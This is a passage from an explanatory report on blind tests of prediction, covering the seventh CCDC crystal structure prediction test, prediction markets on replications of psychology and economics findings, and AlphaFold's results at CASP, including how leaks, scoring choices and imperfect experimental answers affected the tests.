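Twenty-five groups entered the sixth test, which CCDC reported in 2016. The five targets were a small, nearly rigid molecule, a former drug candidate with several polymorphs, a chloride salt containing water, a crystal made of two compounds, and a large flexible molecule. In Technology Networks' *Major Advance in Crystal Structure Prediction Methods*, Colin Groom, then CCDC's executive director, called them "significantly harder" than earlier targets. One method, which again used DFT-D for the final ranking, still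 found an observed structure for each of the five. In 2021 two researchers reported correct predictions that the organisers' matching program had missed because it was too strict.

### The seventh test: generating structures

The seventh test was the largest, with 150 researchers in 28 groups from 14 countries. CCDC split it into two phases, with 22 groups in each, though not all the same ones. In the first, which began in October 2020, groups had up to a year to generate structures for seven targets. CCDC withheld hints it had given in earlier tests, such as the number of independent molecules in the repeating pattern. (Independent molecules are ones that the crystal's symmetry does not make equivalent, and each one adds to the positions and orientations a program must search.) CCDC also included disordered crystals without warning the groups.

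| Target | Groups that tried | Groups that generated each known form |
|---|---|---|
| XXVII, an optoelectronic material with silicon and iodine | 14 | A: 6 |
| XXVIII, a copper compound (published during the test) | 8 | A: 5 |
| XXIX, a small molecule, with a powder pattern as a clue | 19 | A: 1 |
| XXX, cannabinol crystallised with a second compound | 13 | A: 2, B: 3 |
| XXXI, a small agrochemical | 17 | A: 10, B: 9, C: 0 |
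| XXXII, a drug candidate with eleven rotatable bonds | 13 | A: 3 (one doubtful), B: 2 |
| XXXIII, a salt of the drug sulfamethoxazole | 14 | A: 5, B: 4 |

Most attempts in the seventh blind test failed, although at least one group predicted each compound, as CCDC's *Conclusions of the 7th Crystal Structure Prediction Blind Test* stresses. Excluding the copper compound, groups found at least one known form in 29 of 90 attempts. Two groups account for 11 of the 29. Group 20, led by Neumann, succeeded on all seven compounds, and Group 10, from the company XtalPi, missed only XXIX. The other groups succeeded in 18 of 78 attempts, or 23%. Neumann owns a company that sells crystal structure prediction, and the organisers concluded that success now favours commercial providers and their collaborators over purely academic groups.

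Form C of the agrochemical is porous, and solvent molecules hold its pores open. Entrants did not know which solvents the chemists had used, and the organisers did not expect anyone to find Form C.

#### The powder exercise

Chemists often cannot grow a crystal large enough for the usual X-ray method and have only a powder. A powder gives a blurred pattern of peaks that may be too poor to reveal the structure. For target XXIX, the organisers simulated such a pattern, added noise, broadened the peaks, and sent it to entrants as an image. They wanted to test whether a list of predicted structures could make up for the poor data.

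Only Group 20 predicted the correct structure, and it ranked that structure lowest in energy. The crystal has three independent molecules, and only seven of the 19 groups submitted any structures of that kind.

Whether a group passed also depended on how many molecules the program compared, because the crystal is layered and a wrong structure can look right over a short distance. Nine groups had a match when the program overlaid 20 molecules, two when it overlaid 30, and only Group 20 when it overlaid 70 or more. The other group with a match at 30 was Group 10, whose structure had every sixth layer upside down. The structure met the official criteria, but the organisers decided that it was not a true match.

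Matching also went wrong for XXVII. This highly symmetrical molecule exceeded the program's internal limit on the number of comparisons, so the program initially reported only one potential match. Other comparison methods then indicated there were more, and after the organisers corrected the program it found matches from six groups. If they had trusted the first result, they would have reported the target as almost a complete failure.

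#### Guessing the recipe of a two-part crystal

Target XXX combined cannabinol with a second compound. CCDC told entrants that two forms existed, each with a different ratio of the compounds, and asked which two of 1:1, 2:1 and 1:2 were correct. Seven of the 13 groups answered correctly. Two of those seven did no energy calculation for this question and instead compared how many hydrogen bonds each molecule could give and accept.

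There were only three possible pairs, so a random guess had a one in three chance of being right. If all 13 groups had guessed at random, seven or more would have been right about one time in ten. A majority got the ratio right, but this is weak evidence that groups could predict it. The results from Groups 10 and 20 are better evidence, because those groups generated the actual crystal structures and ranked them near the top of their lists.

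#### Leaks

An unrelated laboratory published the structure of the copper compound while the test was under way. CCDC told every entrant, and some groups stopped working on it. The organisers accepted predictions from the others but stated that the exercise was no longer blind. Group 8 said its normal procedure, which draws on the Cambridge Structural Database, had used the molecule's published shape. Group 20 said it had used the structure only to check that its search had found it. Neither group did anything improper, but the five successes out of eight are weak evidence of predictive ability.

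A related compound can also reveal part of an answer. The database already held a bromine-containing version of XXVII that packs very similarly, and the organisers expected this to help. Of the three groups that mentioned using the database for this target, two found the correct structure.

CCDC set an earlier deadline, in June 2021, for the cannabinol target because of a patent application connected with the crystals. Some target molecules may have come from customers of the companies that competed. The team from Genentech, which supplied the drug candidate, stated that nobody had discussed the molecules privately. Two people who helped CCDC analyse the results had also competed, but they joined the analysis only after all entrants could see the results.

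#### Computing cost

The generation phase used more than 46 million processor core hours. Group 20, the most successful group, used 9.5 million and Group 10 used 5.4 million. Heavy use of computing time didn't guarantee success, as Group 3 used 6.7 million hours on three targets and succeeded on one. Van Eijck, by now retired and working alone, used about 30,000 hours across all seven targets. He found Form B of the agrochemical, and the right packing for the core of XXVII but not for its side groups. A test that reported only accuracy would hide the fact that Group 20 used more than 300 times as many hours as he did. The organisers warn against close comparisons because the groups had different hardware, and suggest measuring electricity next time.

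#### Disorder

Two groups blindly predicted disorder, which nobody had done in the earlier tests. Group 20 submitted two versions of one cannabinol crystal and correctly identified them as the major and minor parts of a single disordered structure. In the experimental structure, the end of one molecule's side chain takes one position 89% of the time and another 11%.

Group 24 simulated the motion of XXVII at room temperature and concluded that its bulky side groups were disordered. CCDC's only structure, measured at −183 °C, did not show this disorder. After the deadline, the laboratory that had supplied the compound measured it at 17 °C and found that one of the side groups was disordered, as Group 24 had predicted.

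### The seventh test: ranking structures

In the second phase, from December 2021 to June 2022, CCDC gave all groups the same candidate structures and asked them to rank them by how likely they were to occur. This made it possible to assess a group's ranking separately from its search. Each of the five targets had a list of 100 or 500 structures. Each list included the best predicted version of every known form that the task covered, and the organisers filled the rest mostly with structures that many groups had generated.

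Groups might have recognised their own work, so the organisers disguised it. They altered each structure slightly, by no more than 3% in any measurement, and standardised the names and order of the atoms. They also left out the minor part of one disordered crystal, because nobody had generated it and building it by hand could have given the answer away.

As a side effect, the disguise pushed some molecules into strained shapes. Relaxing the structure with several methods that treat molecules separately then moved it away from the observed crystal, which never happened with DFT-D calculations on the whole crystal. This probably made the separate-molecule methods look somewhat worse than they would in normal use, and anyone who disguises candidate answers for human or AI judges should check for a similar bias.

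Hunnisett and colleagues found that DFT-D methods most consistently ranked the known forms among the lowest in energy. One machine-learning method, which trained a separate neural network for each compound on quantum-mechanical calculations, also performed consistently well and should need much less computation. Other machine-learning methods had mixed results. General-purpose force fields, which use simple formulas for the attraction and repulsion between atoms, did badly, as did a scoring rule that ignored energy. Adding the effects of heat helped for only two targets, XXVII and XXXI.

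### When the observed crystal is not the whole truth

CCDC scores predictions against crystals that somebody has made. A chemist who tries other solvents or temperatures may later make a different crystal of the same molecule, so a prediction scored as wrong may be a polymorph that nobody has made yet. *The seventh blind test* contains several examples of incomplete ground truth.

The clearest example is XXXIII. The chemists' first attempt produced Form A, and every later attempt, including a repeat of the same procedure, produced Form B. Chemists call a form like A a disappearing polymorph. If the first attempt had also produced Form B, CCDC would have known only that form, and the five groups that predicted Form A would have received no credit.

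For the drug candidate XXXII, the DFT-D groups agreed that both observed structures lay more than 4 kJ/mol above the most stable candidate in the list, at low and at room temperature. The organisers concluded that there is probably a more stable polymorph that nobody has seen. Genentech's chemists had tried 80 sets of conditions and found eight forms free of water and solvent. They had determined the structures of only two, but stirring the forms together had shown that Form B was the most stable of the eight between room temperature and 100 °C. If the calculations are right, the more stable polymorph is therefore a ninth form.

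The other possibility is that the calculations share a mistake. The gap of 4 kJ/mol is not much larger than their usual error of 3 kJ/mol, and DFT-D methods are similar to one another, so agreement between groups is weaker evidence than it would be if their methods were independent. Several groups used versions that take more computing time but reduce one known source of error, which makes a shared mistake less likely. Only making the missing crystal would settle the matter. Repeated failures to make it would be weak evidence against it, because a stable form may be very slow to start growing.

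Such cases may be common. Hunnisett and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate by Neumann and Jacco van de Streek that chemists have not found the most stable form of 15% to 45% of drugs in late development. Both work for the prediction company that Neumann founded, so the estimate needs independent support.

The experimental answer can also be wrong. During the test, Genentech's chemists worked out a room-temperature structure for Form B of XXXII from a powder pattern. No prediction matched it, and it changed into a different structure when groups in the ranking phase relaxed it with their own methods. After the test, once the organisers had released the powder data, Group 20 proposed another structure that agreed better with separate nuclear magnetic resonance measurements. The organisers accepted the correction. The predictions had been more accurate than the experimental answer, and the organisers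 discovered this only because they investigated the disagreement instead of marking every group wrong.

Prediction programs always generate far more structures than chemists observe, a problem specialists call overprediction, so most unmatched predictions may not be undiscovered crystals. Overprediction happens partly because many of the separate structures calculated without heat merge into one at realistic temperatures. Group 22 predicted that the cannabinol crystal should also exist in the third ratio, 1:2, which nobody has observed. That could be a discovery or another overprediction, and the test had no way to score it. CCDC published the groups' submitted structures, so if a chemist later makes such a crystal, anyone can check who predicted it.

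Jürgen Harter, CCDC's chief executive, said after the seventh test that he hoped future ones would address ranking, overprediction and disorder. CCDC's web page *The 7th CSP Blind Test*, updated when the results came out in October 2024, does not announce an eighth. Developers have begun to use the old targets as an open benchmark. *OXtal*, which describes an AI model that generates crystal structures directly, includes results for molecules from the sixth and seventh tests. Anyone can now look up those structures, so predicting them is no longer a blind test, even if the developers kept them out of the training data.

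## Prediction markets on replications, 1995 to 2026

CASP and the crystal blind tests score predictions against structures that laboratories have measured. Psychologists and economists have no such measurement for checking a published finding, and the closest substitute is a replication. Since 2012, several research teams have let other scientists bet on replications before the results come out.

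### From idea futures to replications

The idea comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), he complained that universities reward researchers for being popular and telling a good story rather than for being right. He proposed a market in "idea futures", where anyone could bet on how a scientific dispute would turn out. The journal *Social Epistemology* published the paper in 1995.

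One of Hanson's examples is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930. With idea futures, Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds of 1 to 4, in effect claiming at least a 20% chance that he was right. Instead of ignoring or ridiculing him, his opponents would have had to accept that figure or bet enough money to push it down.

Wegener's bet might have taken a century to settle, and Hanson suggested that an official body of geologists could judge it. A bet on a replication is much easier to settle because the result usually arrives within months and the organisers can define success in advance.

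*Gambling Can Save Science* (2015), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the journalist Ed Yong on how the first replication markets began. Anna Dreber, an economist in Stockholm, was talking with friends about a psychology study that she thought was "cute, but unlikely to be true". She wondered how good her instincts were, and her roommate Thomas Pfeiffer told her about Hanson's paper. They opened the first markets in November 2012, on replications from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, in which a large collaboration was repeating studies from three leading journals.

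### How the market sets a price

*Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) describes contracts that paid $1 if a study replicated and nothing if it did not. A price of 55 cents means that the traders as a group put the chance of replication at about 55%. This reading is approximate, but it works better when traders start with equal money, as they did here with $100 each, and make fairly small bets.

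About 50 people traded on 23 claims in the first round, so a buyer might have waited a long time for a seller. Instead, everyone traded with a computer program, the market maker, which always offered a price. It used the logarithmic market scoring rule, another of Hanson's ideas. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, confirm that the first four replication projects with markets all used this rule. The program counts the "yes" and "no" shares it has sold and works out a running total:

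C = b × ln(e^(yes/b) + e^(no/b))

A trader pays the amount by which a purchase raises C. The current price of a "yes" share is e^(yes/b) / (e^(yes/b) + e^(no/b)), which lies between 0 and 1. The number b controls how far a trade moves the price, and Dreber and colleagues set it to 100.

Before anyone trades, C is 100 × ln 2, or 69.3, and the price is 0.50. If a trader buys 50 "yes" shares, C rises to 100 × ln(e^0.5 + 1), or 97.4, so the shares cost $28.10 and the price moves to about 0.62. If the study replicates, the shares pay $50 and the trader gains $21.90; otherwise the trader loses the $28.10.

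Apart from rounding, the gain is 100 × ln(0.62/0.50) and the loss is 100 × ln(0.38/0.50). Each trader is therefore paid according to the old price, the new price and the result, and does best on average by moving the price to the probability they believe. Like the Brier score, the market rewards honesty, as long as the trader has enough money to move the price that far. The organisers also know in advance that the program can lose at most b × ln 2, about $69, on a claim that opens at 0.50.

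A trader's budget usually limits how far they can move prices. A trader who put the whole $100 into one claim could move its price from 50% to 82%, but one who spread it evenly over 23 claims would move each price by only about two points. Traders therefore have a reason to concentrate on the claims where they think the price is most wrong. This is the main theoretical advantage of a market over an ordinary survey, which counts a person's careless guesses as heavily as their informed ones.

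### Keeping the results from the traders

Hanson wanted people with private results to trade on them. In one of his stories, a laboratory spends $300,000 measuring the mass of the neutrino, keeps the answer secret while it bets, then publishes and makes $400,000 as the price moves. In a test of forecasting, such trades would leak the answer, so the organisers of replication markets have tried to keep out people with private results.

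Dreber and colleagues ran two rounds of markets, each lasting two weeks, in November 2012 and October 2014, and chose replications that were due to finish within about two months of the close. Most results were therefore still unknown when trading closed, but the replicating researchers already knew eight of the 23 results in the first round and one of 21 in the second. They had all agreed to tell nobody until trading ended. The organisers barred the 14 traders who were working on replications from betting on the studies they were replicating.

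These rules left gaps. The 14 could still bet on other studies in the same project, and the organisers advertised the second round on the project's mailing list, so some traders probably knew people running the replications. A leak also spreads further in a market than in a survey, because one informed trade changes the price everybody sees.

The timing of the price changes is weak evidence against large-scale leaks of results. Across the first four projects, Gordon and colleagues found that 65% of the eventual reduction in error came in the first hour of trading and 90% within the first week. After that, the error fluctuated without consistently improving. If results had been leaking as the experiments progressed, prices should have become more accurate in the last few days.

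The first round's payment rule was also flawed. Dreber and colleagues paid traders five months after trading closed, and if a replication was still unfinished, they based the payment on the market price instead of the result. A trader who expected a delay therefore had some reason to predict what other traders would think.

Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, used a stricter rule, excluding everyone on the replication team from all the markets. They relied on applicants to say honestly at sign-up whether they belonged to the team or had inside information, and turned away one of 136 in 2019 and none of 88 in 2020.

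A decision market gives the best protection against leaked results, because researchers don't choose which studies to repeat until trading has closed. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which 162 social scientists traded on 41 claims, knowing that the final prices would determine which studies the team repeated. The team replicated the 12 claims with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two picked at random from the other 17.

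The organisers chose some claims at random to give traders a reason to bet on claims in the middle of the range. Without the random picks, those bets would never pay out, and people would trade only on claims that looked certain to be chosen. The organisers also divided each payout by the claim's chance of selection, which multiplied payouts on claims in the middle group by 8.5.

### What the markets got right

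Most of these projects counted a replication as successful if it found an effect in the same direction as the original, with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. To count right and wrong forecasts, researchers treat a price of 50% or more as a prediction that the claim will replicate.

In the psychology project, the teams finished 41 of the 44 replications in time for the paper, and 16 of those (39%) succeeded. The market predicted 29 of the 41 outcomes correctly (71%), which Dreber and colleagues found was significantly better than the 50% expected from coin tosses. A forecaster who predicted that every replication would fail would have been right 25 times (61%), four fewer than the market.

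The economics project was less encouraging for forecasters. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016) repeated 18 laboratory experiments from two leading journals, following analysis plans they had published beforehand, and 11 replicated (*Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*). The market and the survey each predicted 11 of the 18 outcomes correctly, the same score as predicting that every study would replicate.

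In Many Labs 2, teams in many countries repeated each psychology study, and the forecasters made predictions about 24 of the 28 findings. Because the combined samples were large, the project set a much stricter threshold for success, a p-value below 0.0001.

Markets did best on the social science project, reported in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018). According to an *Atlantic* article on The Living Library, the replicators repeated 21 experiments with about five times as many participants as the originals and recruited 206 volunteers for the market. Thirteen experiments replicated, and the market correctly predicted 18 of the 21 outcomes. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018) concluded that the answer to Hanson's question was yes. The post says trading came before the replications,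 whereas the article says the two happened at the same time. If the article is right, somebody may have had partial results while the market was open.

The table gives Gordon and colleagues' figures for these four projects, followed by Chandrashekar and colleagues' figures for their own 28 findings. The psychology row has 40 claims because Gordon and colleagues left out one study that had no survey data. The last column shows how often a forecaster would have been right by always predicting the more common outcome, though nobody could have been sure in advance which outcome that would be.

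| Project | Claims | Replicated | Average market forecast | Average survey forecast | Market right | Survey right | More common outcome every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 40 | 38% | 56% | 55% | 70% | 58% | 63% |
| Economics | 18 | 61% | 75% | 71% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 64% | 65% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| Social science | 21 | 62% | 63% | 61% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
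| These four together | 103 | 49% | 63% | 61% | 73% | 66% | 51% |
| Classic findings (2026 paper) | 28 | 57% | 70% | 65% | 64% | 64% | 57% |

The markets' predictions of failure were much more reliable than their predictions of success. They expected 31 of the 103 findings to fail, and only three of those replicated. They expected the other 72 to replicate, and 47 did, or about two in three.

#### The newer studies

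Students at the University of Hong Kong replicated well-known findings on social behaviour and decision making, and Chandrashekar and colleagues studied prediction markets on the outcomes. The correlation between market price and outcome was 0.43, compared with 0.58 in the pooled data from the four earlier projects. The market's Brier score was 0.22, better than the 0.245 from forecasting the base rate of 57% every time. The correlation was 0.08 in the 2019 round and 0.56 in the 2020 round, but the rounds had only 12 and 16 studies, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Forecasting was also harder than in the earlier projects, because eight of the 28 claims involved several statistical tests and counted as replicated only if a specified number of tests succeeded. The researchers also advise caution because they had not registered an analysis plan.

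The decision market appeared to do better. Ten of the 12 highest-priced claims replicated, compared with four of the 12 lowest-priced, and the Brier score was 0.188, against about 0.25 for the base rate. But most of the claims tested were those on which the market was most confident, which should be easier to separate than a typical mixture. Given that advantage, Holzmeister and colleagues had expected a correlation of 0.67 between price and outcome, but they found 0.505.

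### Why the markets expect too much

On average, forecasters expected more findings to replicate than did. Across the first four projects, the market's average forecast was 14 points too high, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Chandrashekar and colleagues found a similar 13-point gap, but their sample was too small to distinguish it from zero.

Part of the gap may come from the replications. A replication with too few participants can miss a real effect, and its chance of detecting the effect is called its statistical power. The psychology and economics projects planned for about 90% power, assuming that the effect was as large as the original study reported. But published effects tend to be inflated, and if the true effect is half the reported size, a replication planned this way has only about a 37% chance of success. Some forecasts that were counted as wrong may therefore have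 correctly judged that an effect was real.

The social science project fits the low-power explanation. The replicators collected data in two stages, and in the second they had enough participants for 90% power to detect an effect half the original size. The market's average forecast was less than two points too high. Many Labs 2 also had very large samples, but its forecasts were 19 points too high. Low power therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the forecasters probably caused some of the error.

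In psychology, subtracting 17 points from every market price would have given well-calibrated forecasts. When Dreber and colleagues fitted a line to the outcomes, the probability of replication rose by one point for each extra point of price but stayed about 17 points below the price. However, nobody knew the size of the correction in advance. Taking 14 points off every price would have improved the pooled forecasts but made those for the social science project worse.

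#### From a price to the truth of a hypothesis

The over-optimism also affects a calculation that Dreber and colleagues make from the prices. They wanted the probability that the original hypothesis was true, which is different from the probability that the study would replicate. A true hypothesis replicates about as often as the study's power allows, say 90% of the time. A false one should give a significant result in the right direction about 2.5% of the time. If t is the probability that the hypothesis is true, then:

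price = 0.9 × t + 0.025 × (1 − t)

At the average price of 55%, t is 60%, close to the paper's average of 57%, which was calculated using each study's own power. Dreber and colleagues worked backwards through the original study in a similar way and estimated that the typical hypothesis had a 9% chance of being true before anyone tested it.

If the price is too high, so are these estimates. Replacing the price with the observed replication rate of 39% gives t = 42%. If the replications detected true effects less than 90% of the time, t would be higher, because a 39% success rate would then be consistent with more of the hypotheses being true. The calculation shows how to turn a forecast into an estimate of the probability that a hypothesis is true, but the result is sensitive to the price and power used.

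### Do markets beat surveys?

In all these studies, participants gave a probability for each claim in a survey before they traded, so the researchers could compare the market with the plain average of the same people's answers.

In the first comparison, the market was right 71% of the time and the survey 58%. When Dreber and colleagues gave more weight to people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic, the survey's accuracy fell to 50%. The gap between market and survey shrank in later projects. Over the 103 pooled findings, the market was right 73% of the time and the survey 66%, a difference that could be due to chance. The two sets of forecasts were also closely correlated (0.85).

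Gordon and colleagues found that the market had a significantly lower absolute error, which is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome, than the survey (0.384 versus 0.423). But absolute error, unlike the Brier score, rewards exaggeration, and market prices were more extreme than survey averages in every project. Someone who believes that a claim has a 70% chance of replicating has an expected absolute error of 0.42 if they report 0.7, and only 0.30 if they report 1.

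Much of the market's advantage disappears when the survey answers are also made more extreme. Gordon and colleagues rounded each person's answer to yes or no and used the share of yes votes as the forecast. This cut the survey's error to 0.39, almost the same as the market's.

The Brier score is a fairer test, and on that measure the market's lead over the survey is small. The averages, spreads and correlations that Gordon and colleagues published imply scores of about 0.19 for the market and 0.21 for the survey. Holzmeister and colleagues found 0.188 and 0.202, and Chandrashekar and colleagues found 0.22 and 0.24, but neither difference was statistically significant. The market had the better (lower) score each time, so it probably has a real advantage, but only of one or two hundredths of a point.

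Even this comparison may not be fair, because people always answered the survey first and so had already thought about every claim when they began to trade. But knowing that they would soon be betting money may have made them take the survey more seriously. Chandrashekar and colleagues recommend that a future study randomise the order. Until one does, a survey looks like the better choice for an organiser with little money, and Holzmeister and colleagues also describe simple polls as an appealing alternative.

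### Do statistical rules do as well?

Traders can see the original paper, where the simplest evidence is the p-value. Gordon and colleagues split the 103 findings at a p-value of 0.005. About 74% of those at or below that threshold replicated, compared with 28% of those above it. These rates imply that 34 of the 46 findings with stronger evidence replicated, and 16 of the 57 with weaker evidence.

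A forecaster who used this p-value cutoff as a rule, predicting success for the first group and failure for the second, would have correctly predicted 75 of the 103 results. The markets, which drew on hundreds of scientists' hours of reading and trading, also got 75 right.

However, the rule's 0.005 threshold comes from a proposal published in 2018, after the psychology and economics results were known, so a forecaster in 2012 would have had to guess where to set it. Market prices also contain more information than a yes-or-no prediction, and they correlated more strongly with the outcomes (0.58, against 0.46 for the rule).

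#### Predictive power

Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, make a stronger case for statistics. They estimate the probability that a finding with a given p-value will replicate, which they call its predictive power. For a replication of the same size as the original study, the formula is:

r(p) = ∫ [1 − Φ(1.96 − z)] φ(c − z) π(z) dz / ∫ φ(c − z) π(z) dz

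The variable z is a possible true effect, measured in units of the study's standard error, and π(z) is how common effects of that size are in the field. The original study's test statistic is c, which is 1.96 when the p-value is 0.05. The bell curve φ(c − z) measures how well a true effect of z would explain that statistic. The term in square brackets is the chance that a replication of an effect of size z succeeds. The formula averages this chance over all possible true effects, giving most weight to those that are common in the field and fit the original result.

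If the true effect were exactly as large as the original estimate, a finding with a p-value of 0.05 would have a 50% chance of replicating in a study of the same size. Vu and Faridani estimate that the actual chance is 10% in social science, 22% in psychology and 25% in economics. Results that only just reach significance have often been helped by luck, so the true effects tend to be smaller than the estimates. If journals' decisions depend only on the p-value, selective publication doesn't change the chance of replication at a given p-value, because studies with the same p-value are equally likely to be published.

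They then adjusted the formula for the sample sizes the replicators used and compared its forecasts with market prices for 70 studies. They estimated π(z) from the original studies alone, so the replication results did not influence the model. The table shows the Brier scores, with each field weighted equally in the last row.

| Field | Market prices | Predictive power |
|---|---|---|
| Social science | 0.190 | 0.217 |
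| Psychology | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| Economics | 0.226 | 0.188 |
| All three | 0.220 | 0.216 |

Vu and Faridani conclude that their formula slightly outperforms the markets and could replace them at low cost. The formula was also better calibrated, because the markets, as usual, overestimated the chance that studies would replicate. Its overall lead of 0.004 is tiny for 70 studies and comes entirely from economics.

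The market's Brier score of 0.190 for social science also needs checking. According to Gordon and colleagues, the average price in that project was 0.634, the average absolute error was 0.303, and 13 of the 21 claims replicated. These figures imply an average price of about 0.77 for the claims that replicated and 0.42 for those that failed. With the reported rank correlation of 0.84 between price and outcome, the Brier score should be around 0.11, which is far better. The two papers may have used different prices or outcomes, since the project had two groups of traders and two stages of results. If 0.11 is right, the markets' average over the three fields would be about 0.19, clearly better than the formula's 0.216.

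The traders also made their predictions blind, before the results came out, whereas Vu and Faridani chose their model, sample and scoring method years after the results were public. They may well have made the same choices without knowing the results, but the comparison would be more convincing if somebody fixed the formula's forecasts before the next set of replications began.

The argument about resources is harder to answer. A p-value takes no extra money or work, while a market needs organisers, prize money and weeks of attention from dozens of scientists. The p-value is probably good enough for someone who only wants to know which of 500 significant findings to repeat first.

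But the rule works only when there is a usable p-value. Chandrashekar and colleagues could not easily test it on their own 28 findings, because some involved several tests and some of the old papers did not give exact figures. A market or survey can be used for any question that will eventually have a definite answer, even if nobody has a formula for it.

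## AlphaFold and the protein rounds of 2018 to 2026

DeepMind, Google's AI company, first entered CASP in 2018. Its program, AlphaFold, used the same evolutionary evidence that had produced the gains of 2016. Most earlier programs had used that evidence only to decide whether two residues were in contact. AlphaFold's neural network, trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank, estimated the distance between them. A second step then bent a model of the chain until its distances agreed with the estimates. Distances constrain a shape more tightly than contacts do because they also provide information about residues that don't touch.

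CASP divides large proteins into domains, parts that fold more or less independently, and scores each one separately. In 2018 it had 43 free-modelling domains. AlphaFold produced accurate models for 24 of them and the next best group for 14. A model counts as accurate here if it scores at least 0.7 on the TM-score, another measure of backbone similarity, which runs from 0 to 1. AlphaFold's median GDT_TS on these domains was just under 60, compared with around 40 for the best models of earlier rounds on the hardest targets. Models that score 60 are still too rough for drug design.

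Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* describes how academics reacted to the news. Mohammed AlQuraishi, then a research fellow at Harvard, wrote in a widely read blog post that the field felt a "broad sense of existential angst". Academics outnumbered DeepMind's team by about ten to one, and he called the result an indictment of academic science. He also guessed that researchers might reliably predict a protein's overall fold within two more rounds, or four years, if progress continued at that pace.

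It took one round. For CASP14, in 2020, DeepMind rebuilt the program so that a single network took in the related sequences and returned the positions of the atoms. AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4 over all targets. On the hardest ones its median was 87, about 25 points above the next best predictions. Its typical backbone error, leaving out the worst 5% of residues, was about 1 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. CASP's organisers treat a score of about 90 as competitive with an experiment, and AlphaFold 2 passed it on roughly two thirds of the targets. (Lupas and colleagues set the bar at 95, so the share depends on whose standard one accepts.)

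Few structural biologists seem to have expected this so soon. Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, said that it came "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". Janet Thornton, who had worked on protein structure for some fifty years, had begun to think nobody would solve the problem in her lifetime. Both spoke after the event, and DeepMind included Ramakrishnan's comment in its own announcement. But hindsight bias tends to make people understate their surprise, so these accounts are fairly credible. No one seems to have surveyed the field beforehand, so AlQuraishi's post is the nearest thing to a dated forecast.

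### Why a blind result convinced the sceptics

If DeepMind had tested AlphaFold 2 on proteins of its own choosing and published the scores, readers would have had to trust that the network had not seen those proteins or close relatives of them during training, that the company had reported its failures, and that it had not tried several measures before picking one. Confident claims about protein structure prediction from the early 1990s had not held up at the first CASP.

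In CASP, DeepMind controlled none of these choices. Outside laboratories supplied the proteins, CASP had fixed its main measures years earlier, and the assessors knew the entry only as group 427. About a hundred other groups attempted the same targets, which ruled out easy targets as an explanation.

Even so, the scores were so high that some of the organisers worried about cheating. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, told *Science* that group 427 "could not possibly have cheated" on one target, a membrane protein from a single-celled organism called an archaeon. His laboratory had tried for about ten years to solve the protein's structure but could not get it from its X-ray data, so there was no answer to leak. With group 427's model, his team fitted the data in about half an hour.

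The blind result showed less about how the program worked. DeepMind entered as a human group and its staff intervened by hand on a few targets, so the scores did not come entirely from an automatic program. Outsiders could not run the program until July 2021, when the company released the code with its paper. CASP has since tightened its rules, and in 2026 a group that submits no description of its method gets no recognition from the assessors and no talk at the conference.

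DeepMind did not enter the 2022 or 2024 rounds. It announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, just as CASP16 was starting, with results from its own benchmarks. At first it kept the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it) confidential. Scientists can now download them for some non-commercial purposes "at Google DeepMind's sole discretion", according to Understanding AI. Other groups could use AlphaFold 3 through a website in their own CASP16 entries. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, the assessors' report on single proteins, found it better than AlphaFold 2, mostly because it ranked its own predicted structures more reliably. Independent assessors therefore tested AlphaFold 3 under blind conditions, but only as part of other groups' methods.

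### When predictions changed the answer key

The episode with Lupas's protein was a useful test for cheating, but it also meant that a prediction had helped produce the structure CASP would score it against.

This can happen because X-ray crystallographers measure how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays in each direction, but to calculate where the atoms are they also need the phase of each scattered wave, which the detector doesn't record. They often solve this by molecular replacement, in which they take a similar structure, find the position where it best fits the measurements, and use its phases as a first approximation. Before 2020 the similar structure normally had to come from a related protein that someone had already solved, but a sufficiently accurate prediction also works.

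During CASP14 the organisers sent AlphaFold 2 models to the experimenters working on seven unsolved targets. The models helped them solve four of the seven structures, and another team used a model to improve a structure it had already solved. A later analysis found that models from other groups would also have worked in some of these cases.

Much of the apparent error in predicting protein T1029 came from its experimental structure, as with the drug candidate in the seventh crystal structure test. That structure came from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), and the best submitted model scored only 47. Researchers assessing the NMR targets then reanalyzed the measurements, using the AlphaFold 2 model as a guide. The new structure fitted the data better than the original and was closer to the prediction.

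These corrections make the ground truth more accurate but less independent of the predictions. If a crystallographer starts from AlphaFold's model and stops adjusting too early, some of AlphaFold's mistakes will remain in the finished structure. AlphaFold will then score well on those mistakes, and a rival that was right will lose points. How much this matters depends on the data. High-resolution crystal data contain many more observations than atoms to place, so errors in the starting model soon become apparent. Crystallographers also leave about 5% of the measurements out of the fitting and check the finished structure against them, which is a small blind test within the experiment. A low-resolution electron microscope map reveals far fewer of these errors, and an experimenter may accept the predicted position of a loop that the map barely shows.

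Since 2021 any laboratory has been able to run AlphaFold before finishing its own structure, so organisers can no longer assume that a target is free of its influence. They could ask experimenters to record whether they used a prediction, and report scores with and without the targets where one was used. They could also score models against the raw measurements. CASP does this in 2026 for some proteins that move between several shapes. Assessors calculate the measurements that a submitted set of structures would produce and compare them with the actual measurements. This comparison doesn't rely on an interpreted structure, although low-resolution data may fit several quite different answers equally well.

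### What stayed hard in 2022 and 2024

By CASP15, in 2022, AlphaFold 2 was public and most of the leading groups used it in some form. None of the 132 groups in the single-protein category stood out as DeepMind had two years before. The leaders differed mainly on the hardest targets.

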